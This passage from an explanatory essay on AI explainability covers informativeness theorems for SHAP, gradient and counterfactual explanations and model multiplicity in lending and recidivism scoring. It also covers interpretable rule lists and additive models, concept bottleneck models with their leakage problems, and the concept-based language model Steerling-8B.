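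Their framework starts from what the recipient already knows, represented as a set of functions that the model could be, such as all decision trees. Suppose the true function is *f* and the applicant's file is x₀. Once she learns her score, she can discard every function that would have given her a different one. Call the remaining set P. The explanation may let her discard more, which leaves a smaller set E:

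- P = all candidates *g* with g(x₀) = f(x₀)
- E = all *g* in P that would also have produced the same explanation at x₀

An explanation E that equals the prediction P is trivial. For example, if a lender explains a score of 0.85 by repeating that it was 0.85, the explanation is perfectly faithful but rules out none of the possible reasons for the score.

It isn't enough for one or two candidates to drop out. A decision tree gives the same score to everyone in a group and jumps at the boundaries, so its gradient is almost always zero. A gradient of zero does exclude trees with a boundary exactly at the applicant's file. But anyone could shift such a boundary by a hair and get a tree that treats every other person in a sample as before. Günther and colleagues therefore draw a random sample S of *n* people and compare the patterns of scores that each set of functions could give them. An explanation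 is informative for that sample size if

Pr( E|S ⊊ P|S ) > 0

Here P|S is the collection of score patterns available in P, E|S is the corresponding collection for E, and ⊊ means that at least one pattern has disappeared. If no pattern disappears at any sample size, the explanation is uninformative, meaning that the applicant knows no more about how the model treats other files than she knew from her score.

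### Two models with the same explanation

A small example shows how much an explanation can leave open. Suppose a lender looks only at whether applicants have missed a payment and whether they have a short job history. The two features are independent, each is true of half the population, and a risk score above 0.1 means refusal. The lender might be using either of these models:

| Applicant has | Model F | Model G |
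|---|---|---|
| Both defects | 1 (refused) | 1 (refused) |
| One defect | 0 (approved) | 0.25 (refused) |
| Neither | 0 (approved) | −0.5 (approved) |

The applicant has both defects. The average score is 0.25 under either model. Under F, revealing one defect raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5, and revealing the other raises it to 1. The missed payment contributes 0.25 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, for an average of 0.375. Under G, revealing the first defect raises the average to 0.625 and revealing the second raises it to 1, so the missed payment contributes 0.375 in either order. By symmetry, the job history also contributes 0.375 under both models.

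Her score and SHAP values are therefore the same under F and G, but fixing one defect would get her the loan only under F. She can still learn something from the SHAP values about three scores she didn't know, which are the scores of people with only a missed payment, only a short job history, or neither. Because both SHAP values are 0.375, the first two scores must equal the same number *a*, and the third must be −2*a*. We can also rule out a negative *a* by common sense, since people with no defects would then score worse than people with one. But she needs to know whether *a* exceeds 0.1, because if it does, fixing one defect won't get her the loan. She can't work that out from the SHAP values, which are the same whether *a* is 0, as under F, or 0.25, as under G.

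The example illustrates that an informative explanation can still fail to answer the applicant's question. A counterfactual would have worked better in this case, since "without the missed payment you would have been approved" is true of F and false of G. The example does not prove the theorems of Günther and colleagues, who show that SHAP is informative when the features divide the population into a fixed, finite number of groups, as they do here.

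### Why explanations of complex models can be empty

For features that vary continuously, such as income, Günther and colleagues prove the following results.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even if the gradient has an upper limit | Functions with limits on both the gradient and how fast it changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a maximum depth |
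| Anchor with precision below 100% | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a maximum depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth, continuous functions, differentiable functions | Trees with a maximum depth; Lipschitz functions, if the applicant also learns the counterfactual's score |

A Lipschitz function's output changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between inputs. Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals each guarantee a region in which the decision stays the same. Perfect anchors are informative for trees of any depth, and strong counterfactuals are informative for everything in the last row.

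The proof for gradients starts with any candidate function that gives the applicant the right score, however wildly it behaves elsewhere, and any sample of other people. We draw a circle around her file that is small enough to exclude all of them. Inside a still smaller circle, we replace the candidate with the true function, and we join the two pieces smoothly. The resulting function has the true score and gradient at her file, but everyone in the sample keeps the score the candidate gave them. Knowing the gradient therefore rules out none of the scores for the sample that were possible given her score alone. Limiting the function's steepness doesn't prevent this, because a gentle slope can still change direction within a tiny distance. Limiting its curvature does, because the slope must then stay close to its value at her file for some distance around it.

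SHAP can be fooled even though it averages over the whole population. A person's SHAP values depend only on the overall average score and on the scores of people who match her exactly on at least one feature. If features vary continuously, a random sample almost certainly contains no such people. A deep enough decision tree can therefore give the sampled people any scores and still produce the same SHAP values for her.

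A shallow tree has no room for such adjustments. A tree with at most three yes-or-no questions in a row sorts people into at most 2³ = 8 groups. One group contains the applicant, so the tree can give arbitrary scores to only seven other people. If it must also give the right result for a counterfactual file, that number falls to six. The counterfactual is therefore informative, because it rules out some patterns of scores for other people.

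An explanation can be formally informative and still tell an applicant almost nothing. This could happen with a tree that Freiesleben and colleagues grew without a limit on German Credit, which reached a depth of 16. A tree that deep could have 65,536 groups, and the counting argument restricts its behaviour only on samples of about that many people. Günther and colleagues say that informativeness is necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient, and they leave measuring the amount of information to later work.

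The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. A consumer organisation that collected 10,000 gradients from a lender could exclude no more functions than it could from the 10,000 scores alone. This depends heavily on the framework's definition of "exclude", under which a function is excluded only if it is impossible. A function with a hidden kink at each of the 10,000 files is possible, though most people would consider it very unlikely. If all the gradients pointed the same way, people would reasonably infer a steady slope. Günther and colleagues do not rule out this kind of reasoning about probability. Their results also cover only tabular data, such as the rows of features in a loan file, and not text or language models.

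The theorems support a conclusion close to Rudin's, but for a different reason. Rudin objected that explanations approximate the model and are sometimes wrong. Günther and colleagues show that explanations can still mislead when the software computes them perfectly and the lender is honest. They don't conclude that the methods are useless. An engineer looking for bugs can check a misleading hint with little effort, while an applicant or a doctor may act on it.

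Their remedy is to give recipients guarantees about the model along with the explanation. Suppose a counterfactual file has a risk score of 0.3, the cutoff is 0.5, and the lender guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.1 per unit of difference between two files. Every file within two units of the counterfactual then scores at most 0.5 and gets approval, so the applicant knows how far she can stray from it. The guarantee helps her only if someone tells her about it. If a lender uses a shallow decision tree but keeps its depth secret, she is no better off than if the tree were deep. She also can't check the guarantee from her letter, so she has to trust the lender or an auditor.

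Ulrike von Luxburg, who co-wrote the paper, applies the argument to law in a talk on the December programme of NeurIPS (2026), a machine learning conference. In the abstract, she questions the use of post-hoc explanations of complex models for legal purposes and proposes adding "concrete, valid interpretations" to them.

### Errors somewhere near the applicant

An applicant who thinks the lender misjudged her has a narrower question, whether an explanation can show that the refusal should be reversed. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations can't. They distinguish two senses in which a refusal can be wrong. It is wrong in the stronger sense if she would have repaid, which nobody can observe in advance. For the weaker sense, let p(x) be the true share of people with her features, x, who repay, and let τ be the share above which the lender will lend. The lender doesn't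 know p(x), so it applies an estimate, p̂, to the features it has on record, x̃. The refusal is wrong in the weaker sense if p(x) is above τ but p̂(x̃) is not.

People often suspect an error because an explanation clashes with a rule of thumb, such as the rule that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a clash in their deep tree, which refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. The example is extreme because they picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The tree was also a poor model. It classified 68% of test applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for roughly 70%.

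If the rule of thumb applies, exactly one of those two decisions is wrong, but the explanation doesn't show which. Freiesleben and colleagues construct a case in which the approval is wrong. Suppose the cutoff for a loan is a 0.5 chance of repaying, and the lender's model doubles the true chance of everyone below the cutoff. An applicant with a true chance of 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. Another with a true chance of 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is approved. The first applicant can truthfully complain that the lender approved someone almost identical to her, but the lender should have refused them both.

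They prove similar results for the other methods. If an anchor conflicts with a sound rule about what should be enough for a loan, the decision for some similar applicant is wrong, though not necessarily hers. If LIME shows a factor pushing in the wrong direction, we may be able to conclude only that the estimate for some similar applicant is off, perhaps by too little to change any decision. These results assume that the rule of thumb is right, and often it isn't. For example, a lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

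### Wrong data and overlooked facts

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that, by the lender's own standards, should reverse a decision: wrong data, overlooked facts, and equally good models that give different results.

If the applicant can prove that her record is wrong, and the model would approve her with the correct values, the lender can defend the refusal only by casting doubt on its own model. To find out whether a correction would matter, she needs to see her file and have what Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access, the ability to try out other inputs. In the two-feature example, suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. Correcting it gets her the loan under model F but not under G. She can't work out from her SHAP values whether the correction would get her the loan, but she can find out with a single what-if query.

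Overlooked facts are facts the model never took as input. For example, a student accused of cheating might produce dated drafts of the essay. The applicant's botched bank transfer is probably another example. The record is accurate, because the lender didn't receive the payment on time, but it doesn't show that the bank was at fault.

Freiesleben and colleagues support the argument for hearing new facts with a theorem that a decision-maker who gets more evidence, and makes the best use of it, is wrong no more often on average. As stated, the theorem requires a decision cutoff of 50%. Suppose a lender approves only people with more than a 90% chance of repaying, and each member of a group appears to have a 92% chance. The lender approves them all, and 8% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then shows that half of the group will certainly repay and the other half have an 84% chance. The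 lender now refuses the second half, and 42% of its decisions are wrong, all of them refusals of people who would have repaid. The extra evidence still cuts the lender's losses if the high cutoff reflects the cost of a default. The argument is therefore sound from the lender's point of view, but it doesn't guarantee fewer mistaken refusals. In practice, the lender also has no model of how botched transfers affect repayment, so the two sides have to negotiate.

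### Equally accurate models that disagree

Training involves many choices that nobody can fully justify, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.

Suppose a lender could have trained 100 equally good models, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, and they want lenders to report this figure to applicants. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) likewise shows how to compute a "flip probability", the chance that another equally good model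 would change one person's result.

This evidence is weaker than a proven error in the data. The guaranteed chance of a mistake is the smaller of the two shares, so it cannot exceed 50%. The applicant needs a further principle about who gets the benefit of the doubt to argue that a possibly wrong decision should be reversed.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) proposes such a principle for prisons. Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia has used since 2009 to predict whether prisoners will return to prison after release. They used records of past releases to build 78 scorecards with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 scorecards made the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people, and two scorecards picked at random agreed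 about a person 91% of the time. Most disagreements were about people close to the cutoff.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the scorecards, on the legal principle that doubt favours the defendant. Compared with their basic scorecards, this cut the share of non-reoffenders labelled as risks from 43% to 28%. It also raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%, though RisCanvi misses 84%. Their argument relies on a high score being a punishment. A lender could reply that refusing a loan isn't a punishment, and that it would have to pay for the extra defaults.

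The 78 scorecards gave very different weights to the same facts, even though they mostly agreed on the result. A prisoner could get the same prediction from two of them but different explanations. Even where the decision isn't arbitrary, the stated reason may depend on which model the authorities happened to choose.

Disagreement may be more common elsewhere. Singh and Castillo required every scorecard to lower a prisoner's risk for progress in rehabilitation, which probably made the scorecards more alike, and they note that studies of other data, including COMPAS's, have often found more disagreement. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues trained two similarly accurate models for a selective American university. The models gave different scores to over 70% of applicants, though their ten-point scale reveals more differences than a yes/no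 prediction would. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. The officers read whole applications and used no score as a cutoff, so they had plenty of other grounds for a decision, a protection that people refused by an automated lender don't have.

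Philosophers also disagree about whether arbitrary decisions wrong anyone. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, reports Creel and Hellman's view that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't wrong in itself unless some other right requires it not to be arbitrary. The study argues that this exception applies to patients, because they can't meaningfully consent to decisions whose rationale varies between equally valid models.

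### When a counterfactual supports a challenge

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are less dismissive of counterfactuals than Freiesleben and colleagues, partly because they set a lower bar. They ask whether the information shows a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review, rather than enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the applicant who would have got the loan by asking for 38 more has a good case, since one of two nearly identical decisions must be wrong. But Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most models make errors somewhere near any given person. If any nearby error were enough, lenders would have to review almost everyone. (Courts and statutes set their own standards for what an explanation has to make possible.)

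Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough to justify demanding a review, even if the same person would also have got the interview with another year's experience. The informativeness theorems matter little here, because the complaint is about how the model treated one person and doesn't require any conclusion about other cases. But Huang and Grote add that the result must depend on race robustly enough, which a single weak counterfactual can't establish.

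In other discrimination cases, the counterfactual is only one step. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, argued in a lawsuit that employers had rejected him because of personality tests. His case depended on the counterfactual that better test results would have got him an interview. It also required evidence that his illness had lowered those results but didn't affect his ability to do the work.

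Counterfactuals are less helpful to someone who is an exception to a generally sound pattern. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model labels as at risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that he wouldn't be at risk if he ate meat. The model has picked up a real connection, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to challenge the prediction only if he knows enough medicine to see why the connection fails in his case.

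They consider counterfactuals a poor tool for finding errors in the data. A mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio will discover the error only if the counterfactual she receives happens to mention that ratio. The bank could instead show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

The main obstacle is that many counterfactuals are true of any decision, and the lender chooses which one to give. It has an incentive to say "with more savings" rather than anything that suggests discrimination. Huang and Grote would therefore let people ask the model their own questions, much like the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want, and would provide case workers because applicants may not know what to ask. The number of questions has to be limited, since someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. But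 a thorough check for discrimination takes many questions. For example, a model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if both were. With five protected characteristics, there are 31 combinations to test.

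## Models for tables and images whose steps can be read

A lender's model has to be tested on 31 combinations of characteristics only because nobody can read it. If it were a five-line scorecard, anyone could see whether it listed race or gender, though someone would still have to test whether another line, such as postcode, stood in for them. Researchers have built readable models and measured how well they predict. These measurements show how much accuracy a lender or hospital would lose by using one, but not whether an applicant or patient would understand it.

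### Rule lists and point scores

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader goes through them in order and stops at the first one that applies. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
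- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to check one by one, so CORELS uses theorems to eliminate most of them in advance. It took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

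Rudin compares this list with the commercial COMPAS score, which requires more than 130 facts about each person. On the Broward County data, the two had similar rates of false alarms and of missed arrests. A long questionnaire also makes typing errors more likely. If clerks get 1% of the answers wrong, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to weigh it separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, whereas they could see the same omission by reading the rule list.

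According to Rudin, COMPAS's documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. Only secrecy makes it opaque.

People can read a rule and still find it unacceptable. The first rule on the list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. A defendant could spot this immediately and object to it, which he couldn't do with a secret score.

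Scoring systems work like the lender's scorecard. Doctors have developed hundreds of them by hand, but an algorithm can also choose the lines and the points. Rudin's example has five lines, each of which adds or subtracts one point, and the total gives the risk of arrest within three years of release:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − total))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests gets one point for his age and one for the arrests. If no other line applies, his total is 2 and his risk is 73%. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model to whole numbers tends to make its predictions worse, but finding the best whole numbers is a hard computational problem.

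### Additive models

A scorecard charges the same for every missed payment. An additive model has a separate curve for each feature, so the second missed payment can count for much more than the first:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here f₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve learned from the data. Suppose the lender's model starts everyone at a risk of 0.15. The missed-payments curve adds 0.10 for one missed payment and 0.50 for two. The curve for time in the job adds 0.30 at six months, 0.15 at one year and almost nothing after five years. The woman with one missed payment and six months in her job gets 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.55, just above the cutoff of 0.5. Another six months in the job would lower her risk to 0.40. The explanation is exact because it is the same sum the model computes.

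*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes how later versions added terms for pairs of features, such as a short job history together with a missed payment. These terms make the model more flexible but harder to read, since a model with 20 features has 20 curves and 190 possible pairs. The best-known current version is the explainable boosting machine from Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) presents it as completely interpretable and about as accurate as leading black boxes.

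A set of pneumonia models is the classic example of what such curves can reveal. In the 1990s, researchers tried to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One readable model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the data because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. Sending them home could have killed them. The researchers decided against a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same rule without anyone noticing. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the data. The asthma effect appeared as a separate term, which doctors could correct or remove.

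An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this error, because the asthma rule improves predictions for patients from the same hospitals. The additive model made the rule visible, but only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could see why it was dangerous.

### How much accuracy readable models give up

In 2018, Rudin called it a "myth" that readable models have to be less accurate. The claim mainly concerns tables of meaningful features, such as loan files and criminal records. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a black box, and proposed banning black boxes for high-stakes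 decisions wherever an equally good readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build. She also concedes that companies have little incentive to build them, because it is hard to charge for each use of a three-rule model that anyone can copy.

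Recent comparisons largely support Rudin on tables, at least for additive models. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, while four black boxes scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. It also made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one of the black boxes took about 19 minutes.

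*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The explainable boosting machine had the best average rank overall, but its lead came from the 16 artificial datasets. On the 24 real datasets, it was a close second, with an AUC of 0.9080 against 0.9094 for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Two readable models that were more compact trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points on average.

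Readable models sometimes perform much worse than less readable ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compared three of them with XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, using a measure that gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. On one dataset, logistic regression, which works much like a scorecard, scored 0.358, while XGBoost scored 0.974. A decision tree scored 0.932 on that dataset, so much of the gap came from the choice of readable model. But XGBoost beat all three on six of the seven datasets.

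The interpretable models that are about as accurate as black boxes are usually not the easiest for a layperson to read. An analyst with a screen and some time can read an additive model with dozens of curves. A refused applicant would probably prefer a list of three rules, but making a model that short is more likely to reduce its accuracy.

### Concept bottlenecks

Rule lists and additive models need inputs that mean something on their own, and a pixel in an x-ray or a single line in a bank statement means very little. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea for such data, in which one part of the model turns the raw input into scores for named concepts and another part computes the answer from those scores alone. Developers can convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match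 people's labels for that concept.

Suppose a lender trains such a model on applicants' bank transactions. Another applicant has had the same job for years, but her bank also botched a transfer. The model gives her these scores between 0 and 1:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | After the clerk's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Payment record | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
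| Job stability | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | | | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The threshold is 2.5, so the lender refuses her. She shows a clerk a letter in which the bank admits its mistake. The clerk raises her payment record from 0.4 to 0.9, which brings the total to 3.3, and she gets the loan. A correction to 0.5 would have been enough. With an ordinary network, the clerk would have had no payment-record score to correct.

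Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee x-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Replacing two concept scores with the values radiologists recorded cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist worked with the model, so the simulation shows how much accurate corrections would help but not how often doctors would make them.

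Even without corrections, the bottleneck was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on the x-rays. On photographs of 200 bird species it was less accurate, with an error rate of 19.9% compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Radiologists use the x-ray concepts to assign the grade, which may be why the concepts lose little information.

More recent results for images also show a cost. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, built bottlenecks in which an average of five concepts account for at least 95% of a decision:

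| Task | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.67% correct | 73.70% correct |
| Skin lesions | 79.37% | 72.75% |
| 1,000 general categories | 76.15% | 72.18% |

These bottlenecks beat earlier ones, but De Santis says in MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* that "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours". For skin lesions, the gap is nearly seven percentage points, and a patient might reasonably care more about that than about the explanation.

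Prototype networks, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, are another readable design for images. They compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, so the explanation takes the form "this looks like that". But the network measures likeness with its internal numbers, so two patches may match for a reason people can't see.

In a concept bottleneck model, people can read only the steps from the concepts to the output. The clerk can see that a payment record score of 0.4 hurt the applicant, but not how the network got 0.4 from her transactions.

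### When a concept score carries other information

The clerk's correction makes sense only if the payment score is really about payments. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. They trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so the correct answer to both was always no. A second network then had to tell from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. If the scores had reflected only their named concepts, it would have done no better than chance (50%), but it was right 69% of the time.

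The scores weren't exactly zero. A digit that looks a little like a 4 might get 0.08 and another 0.02, and these small differences contain information about the digit's shape. This is concept leakage, and it happened even though the researchers had trained the concept scores before introducing the odd-or-even task. Similarly, a payment score of 0.41 rather than 0.43 could give the rest of the lender's model information about where an applicant shops.

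Leakage can make a correction dangerous. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. During training, the model may learn to encode clues about spread in the score for tumour grade, which is supposed to describe how aggressive the tumour looks. A doctor who corrects the grade also erases those clues, so the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

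High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that, on artificial data, both got more than 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the answers right. When all the concept scores were replaced with the true values, one model did as well as a predictor trained on the true values, while the other fell 30 percentage points short. For simple bottlenecks, a shortfall like this proves leakage, but a model that matches the predictor may still have it.

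Parisini and colleagues therefore also measure leakage directly. For a concept with true value *c* and predicted score *ĉ*, and an answer *y*, they compute

leakage = ( I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y) ) / H(y), or zero if that is negative

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. In the digit example, I(c, y) is zero because the true concepts never vary, so any information the scores carry about whether a digit is odd or even counts as leakage. A similar formula measures how much information the scores carry about one another.

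A low leakage score can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.0017, against 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and makes almost no use of its concepts.

Another test replaces the concepts with random words. When De Santis and colleagues tried this on an earlier method, its accuracy in classifying birds stayed close to that of a black box. The method had labelled each concept only on pictures of the species that concept was supposed to describe, so learning a "concept" was nearly the same as learning the species.

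### Removing leakage, or living with it

Mahinpei and colleagues found that several obvious remedies fail, including training the concepts separately, adding unnamed units for the missing information, and forcing the scores to be uncorrelated. Turning each score into a yes or no removes the small differences, and Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in models that do this. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes/no concepts can reveal a surprising amount if there are enough of them. De Santis and colleagues reduce leakage by limiting the number of concepts per decision, although their bottlenecks with random words still do much better than chance.

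Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty during training for anything in a score that its concept doesn't explain. They measured how much the scores reveal about relevant facts that are not on the concept list:

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | Leakage, strictest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Accuracy, strictest penalty |
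|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial 3D shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

The penalty removed all the leakage on the artificial shapes but hardly any on the photographs of objects. On the shapes, accuracy collapsed because the named concepts contained little information about the answer. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the lost accuracy as a defect, since it shows how much the ordinary model had relied on hidden information.

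Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) draws the opposite conclusion in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. With only 22 concepts for the birds, a bottleneck without leakage got 47.61% right. One with 500 additional unnamed units got 73.31% right, predicted the concepts about as well, and responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it preserves the missing information and keeps it separate from the part of each score that people correct. According to *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), leaked information about the answer can be useful if developers control it well, but leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

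The unnamed units are a serious problem for a refused applicant. Suppose her three concepts add up to 2.7, which is above the threshold, but the unnamed units subtract 0.4. The lender refuses her at 2.3, and none of the concepts in her letter explains why. An honest lender would have to mention the 0.4 in the letter, but the applicant would have no way to dispute it.

Corrections are also less safe than the loan example suggests, because a clerk rarely checks every concept. Suppose the applicant with the botched transfer lost her job last week, so her job stability should be 0. With both corrections, the total is 0.6 + 1.8 + 0 = 2.4, and the loan is still refused. But the two errors had cancelled out, so if the clerk corrects only the payment record, the applicant gets a loan she may not be able to repay.

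*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that corrections can do harm even when leakage comes arbitrarily close to meeting the conditions for being benign. The researchers also corrected 50 bird concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, using models already trained to be reliable once all 50 were correct. In 91.2% of the sequences, the average error rose above its starting level at some point. Penalising such increases during training cut this to 51.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the increases were probably small, and 50 corrections offer many chances for one, but a clerk who stops after the first correction cannot tell whether it helped.

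### Who chooses and names the concepts

Radiologists supplied the concepts for the knee x-rays and labelled the images. The original labels for the bird photographs contained many errors, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow, regardless of what the individual photograph showed.

De Santis and colleagues automated the whole process. They use a sparse autoencoder to break a trained image network's activations down into simpler patterns. The language model GPT-4.1 then names each pattern by comparing ten images that strongly activate it with ten that don't. It also labels up to about 1,000 images by whether the named concept is present in each, and the researchers train the bottleneck on those labels. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept.

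This avoids some of the absurd concepts that language models produce when asked for a list in advance, such as "warm to the touch" for photographs of skin lesions. But De Santis and colleagues had no correct labels against which to check GPT-4.1's, so a high score for concept accuracy means only that the bottleneck's predictions match GPT-4.1's labels. Some concept names were doubtful, including several for moles that referred to skin tone, probably because the software had highlighted the skin around the mole and GPT-4.1 overinterpreted this.

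A concept's name can be accurate and still mean nothing to the person affected, like "insufficient tenure" in a refusal letter. One of the bottleneck models wrongly classified a lesion as a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. A dermatologist could look at the photograph and disagree that the nests are there, but a patient would need a dermatologist's help to do so.

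Researchers have also built concept bottlenecks into language models, where the number of possible concepts is far larger. But even when the list is short and the words are familiar, a word can have a technical definition that readers don't see. To train the lender's model, loan officers would have to label thousands of old files for "affordability", and the model would learn whatever they counted as affordable. One officer might treat money sent to relatives abroad as a fixed cost, and another might ignore it. The applicant knows the word, but to dispute her score of 0.2 she would need to know which of her expenses the officers had counted.

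## Language models trained to compute with named concepts

A lender's model can work with three concepts because it answers only one question. A language model might write about tax law in one paragraph and knee pain in the next, so it needs thousands of concepts, and nobody could label its training text by hand for all of them. Madsen and colleagues point out that an earlier concept bottleneck for language models covered only narrow tasks, such as sorting news stories into world, sport, business and technology.

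Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a concept-based model for general text with about 8 billion weights. The company released the model in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues published the technical report in June. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Guide Labs promised in its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that the model could trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

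### Five conditions and how Guide Labs builds them in

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training makes explanations causally faithful, which takes the first three conditions below, and semantically faithful, which takes the other two:

| Condition | What it requires | How Guide Labs builds it in |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The model computes its output with the concept variables | A concept module sits between the last ordinary layer and the output |
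| Agreement | The explanation predicts what an edit to a concept will do | The module only adds up contributions, so anyone can calculate the effect of removing one |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for such edits | Training hides random words, and a later phase practises concept edits |
| Interpretation | Each concept's description is accurate | Labels on the training text tie each variable to a description written beforehand |
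| Coverage | The concepts account for enough of the output, and the explanation states the rest | Training penalises whatever the concepts leave unexplained |

For the sake of validity, Steerling is a diffusion language model rather than one that writes one word at a time from left to right. During training, software replaces random tokens with a marker that means "no information here", and the model learns to restore the original tokens. To write, it starts with a block of 64 markers, fills in the position it is most confident about, and repeats until no markers remain.

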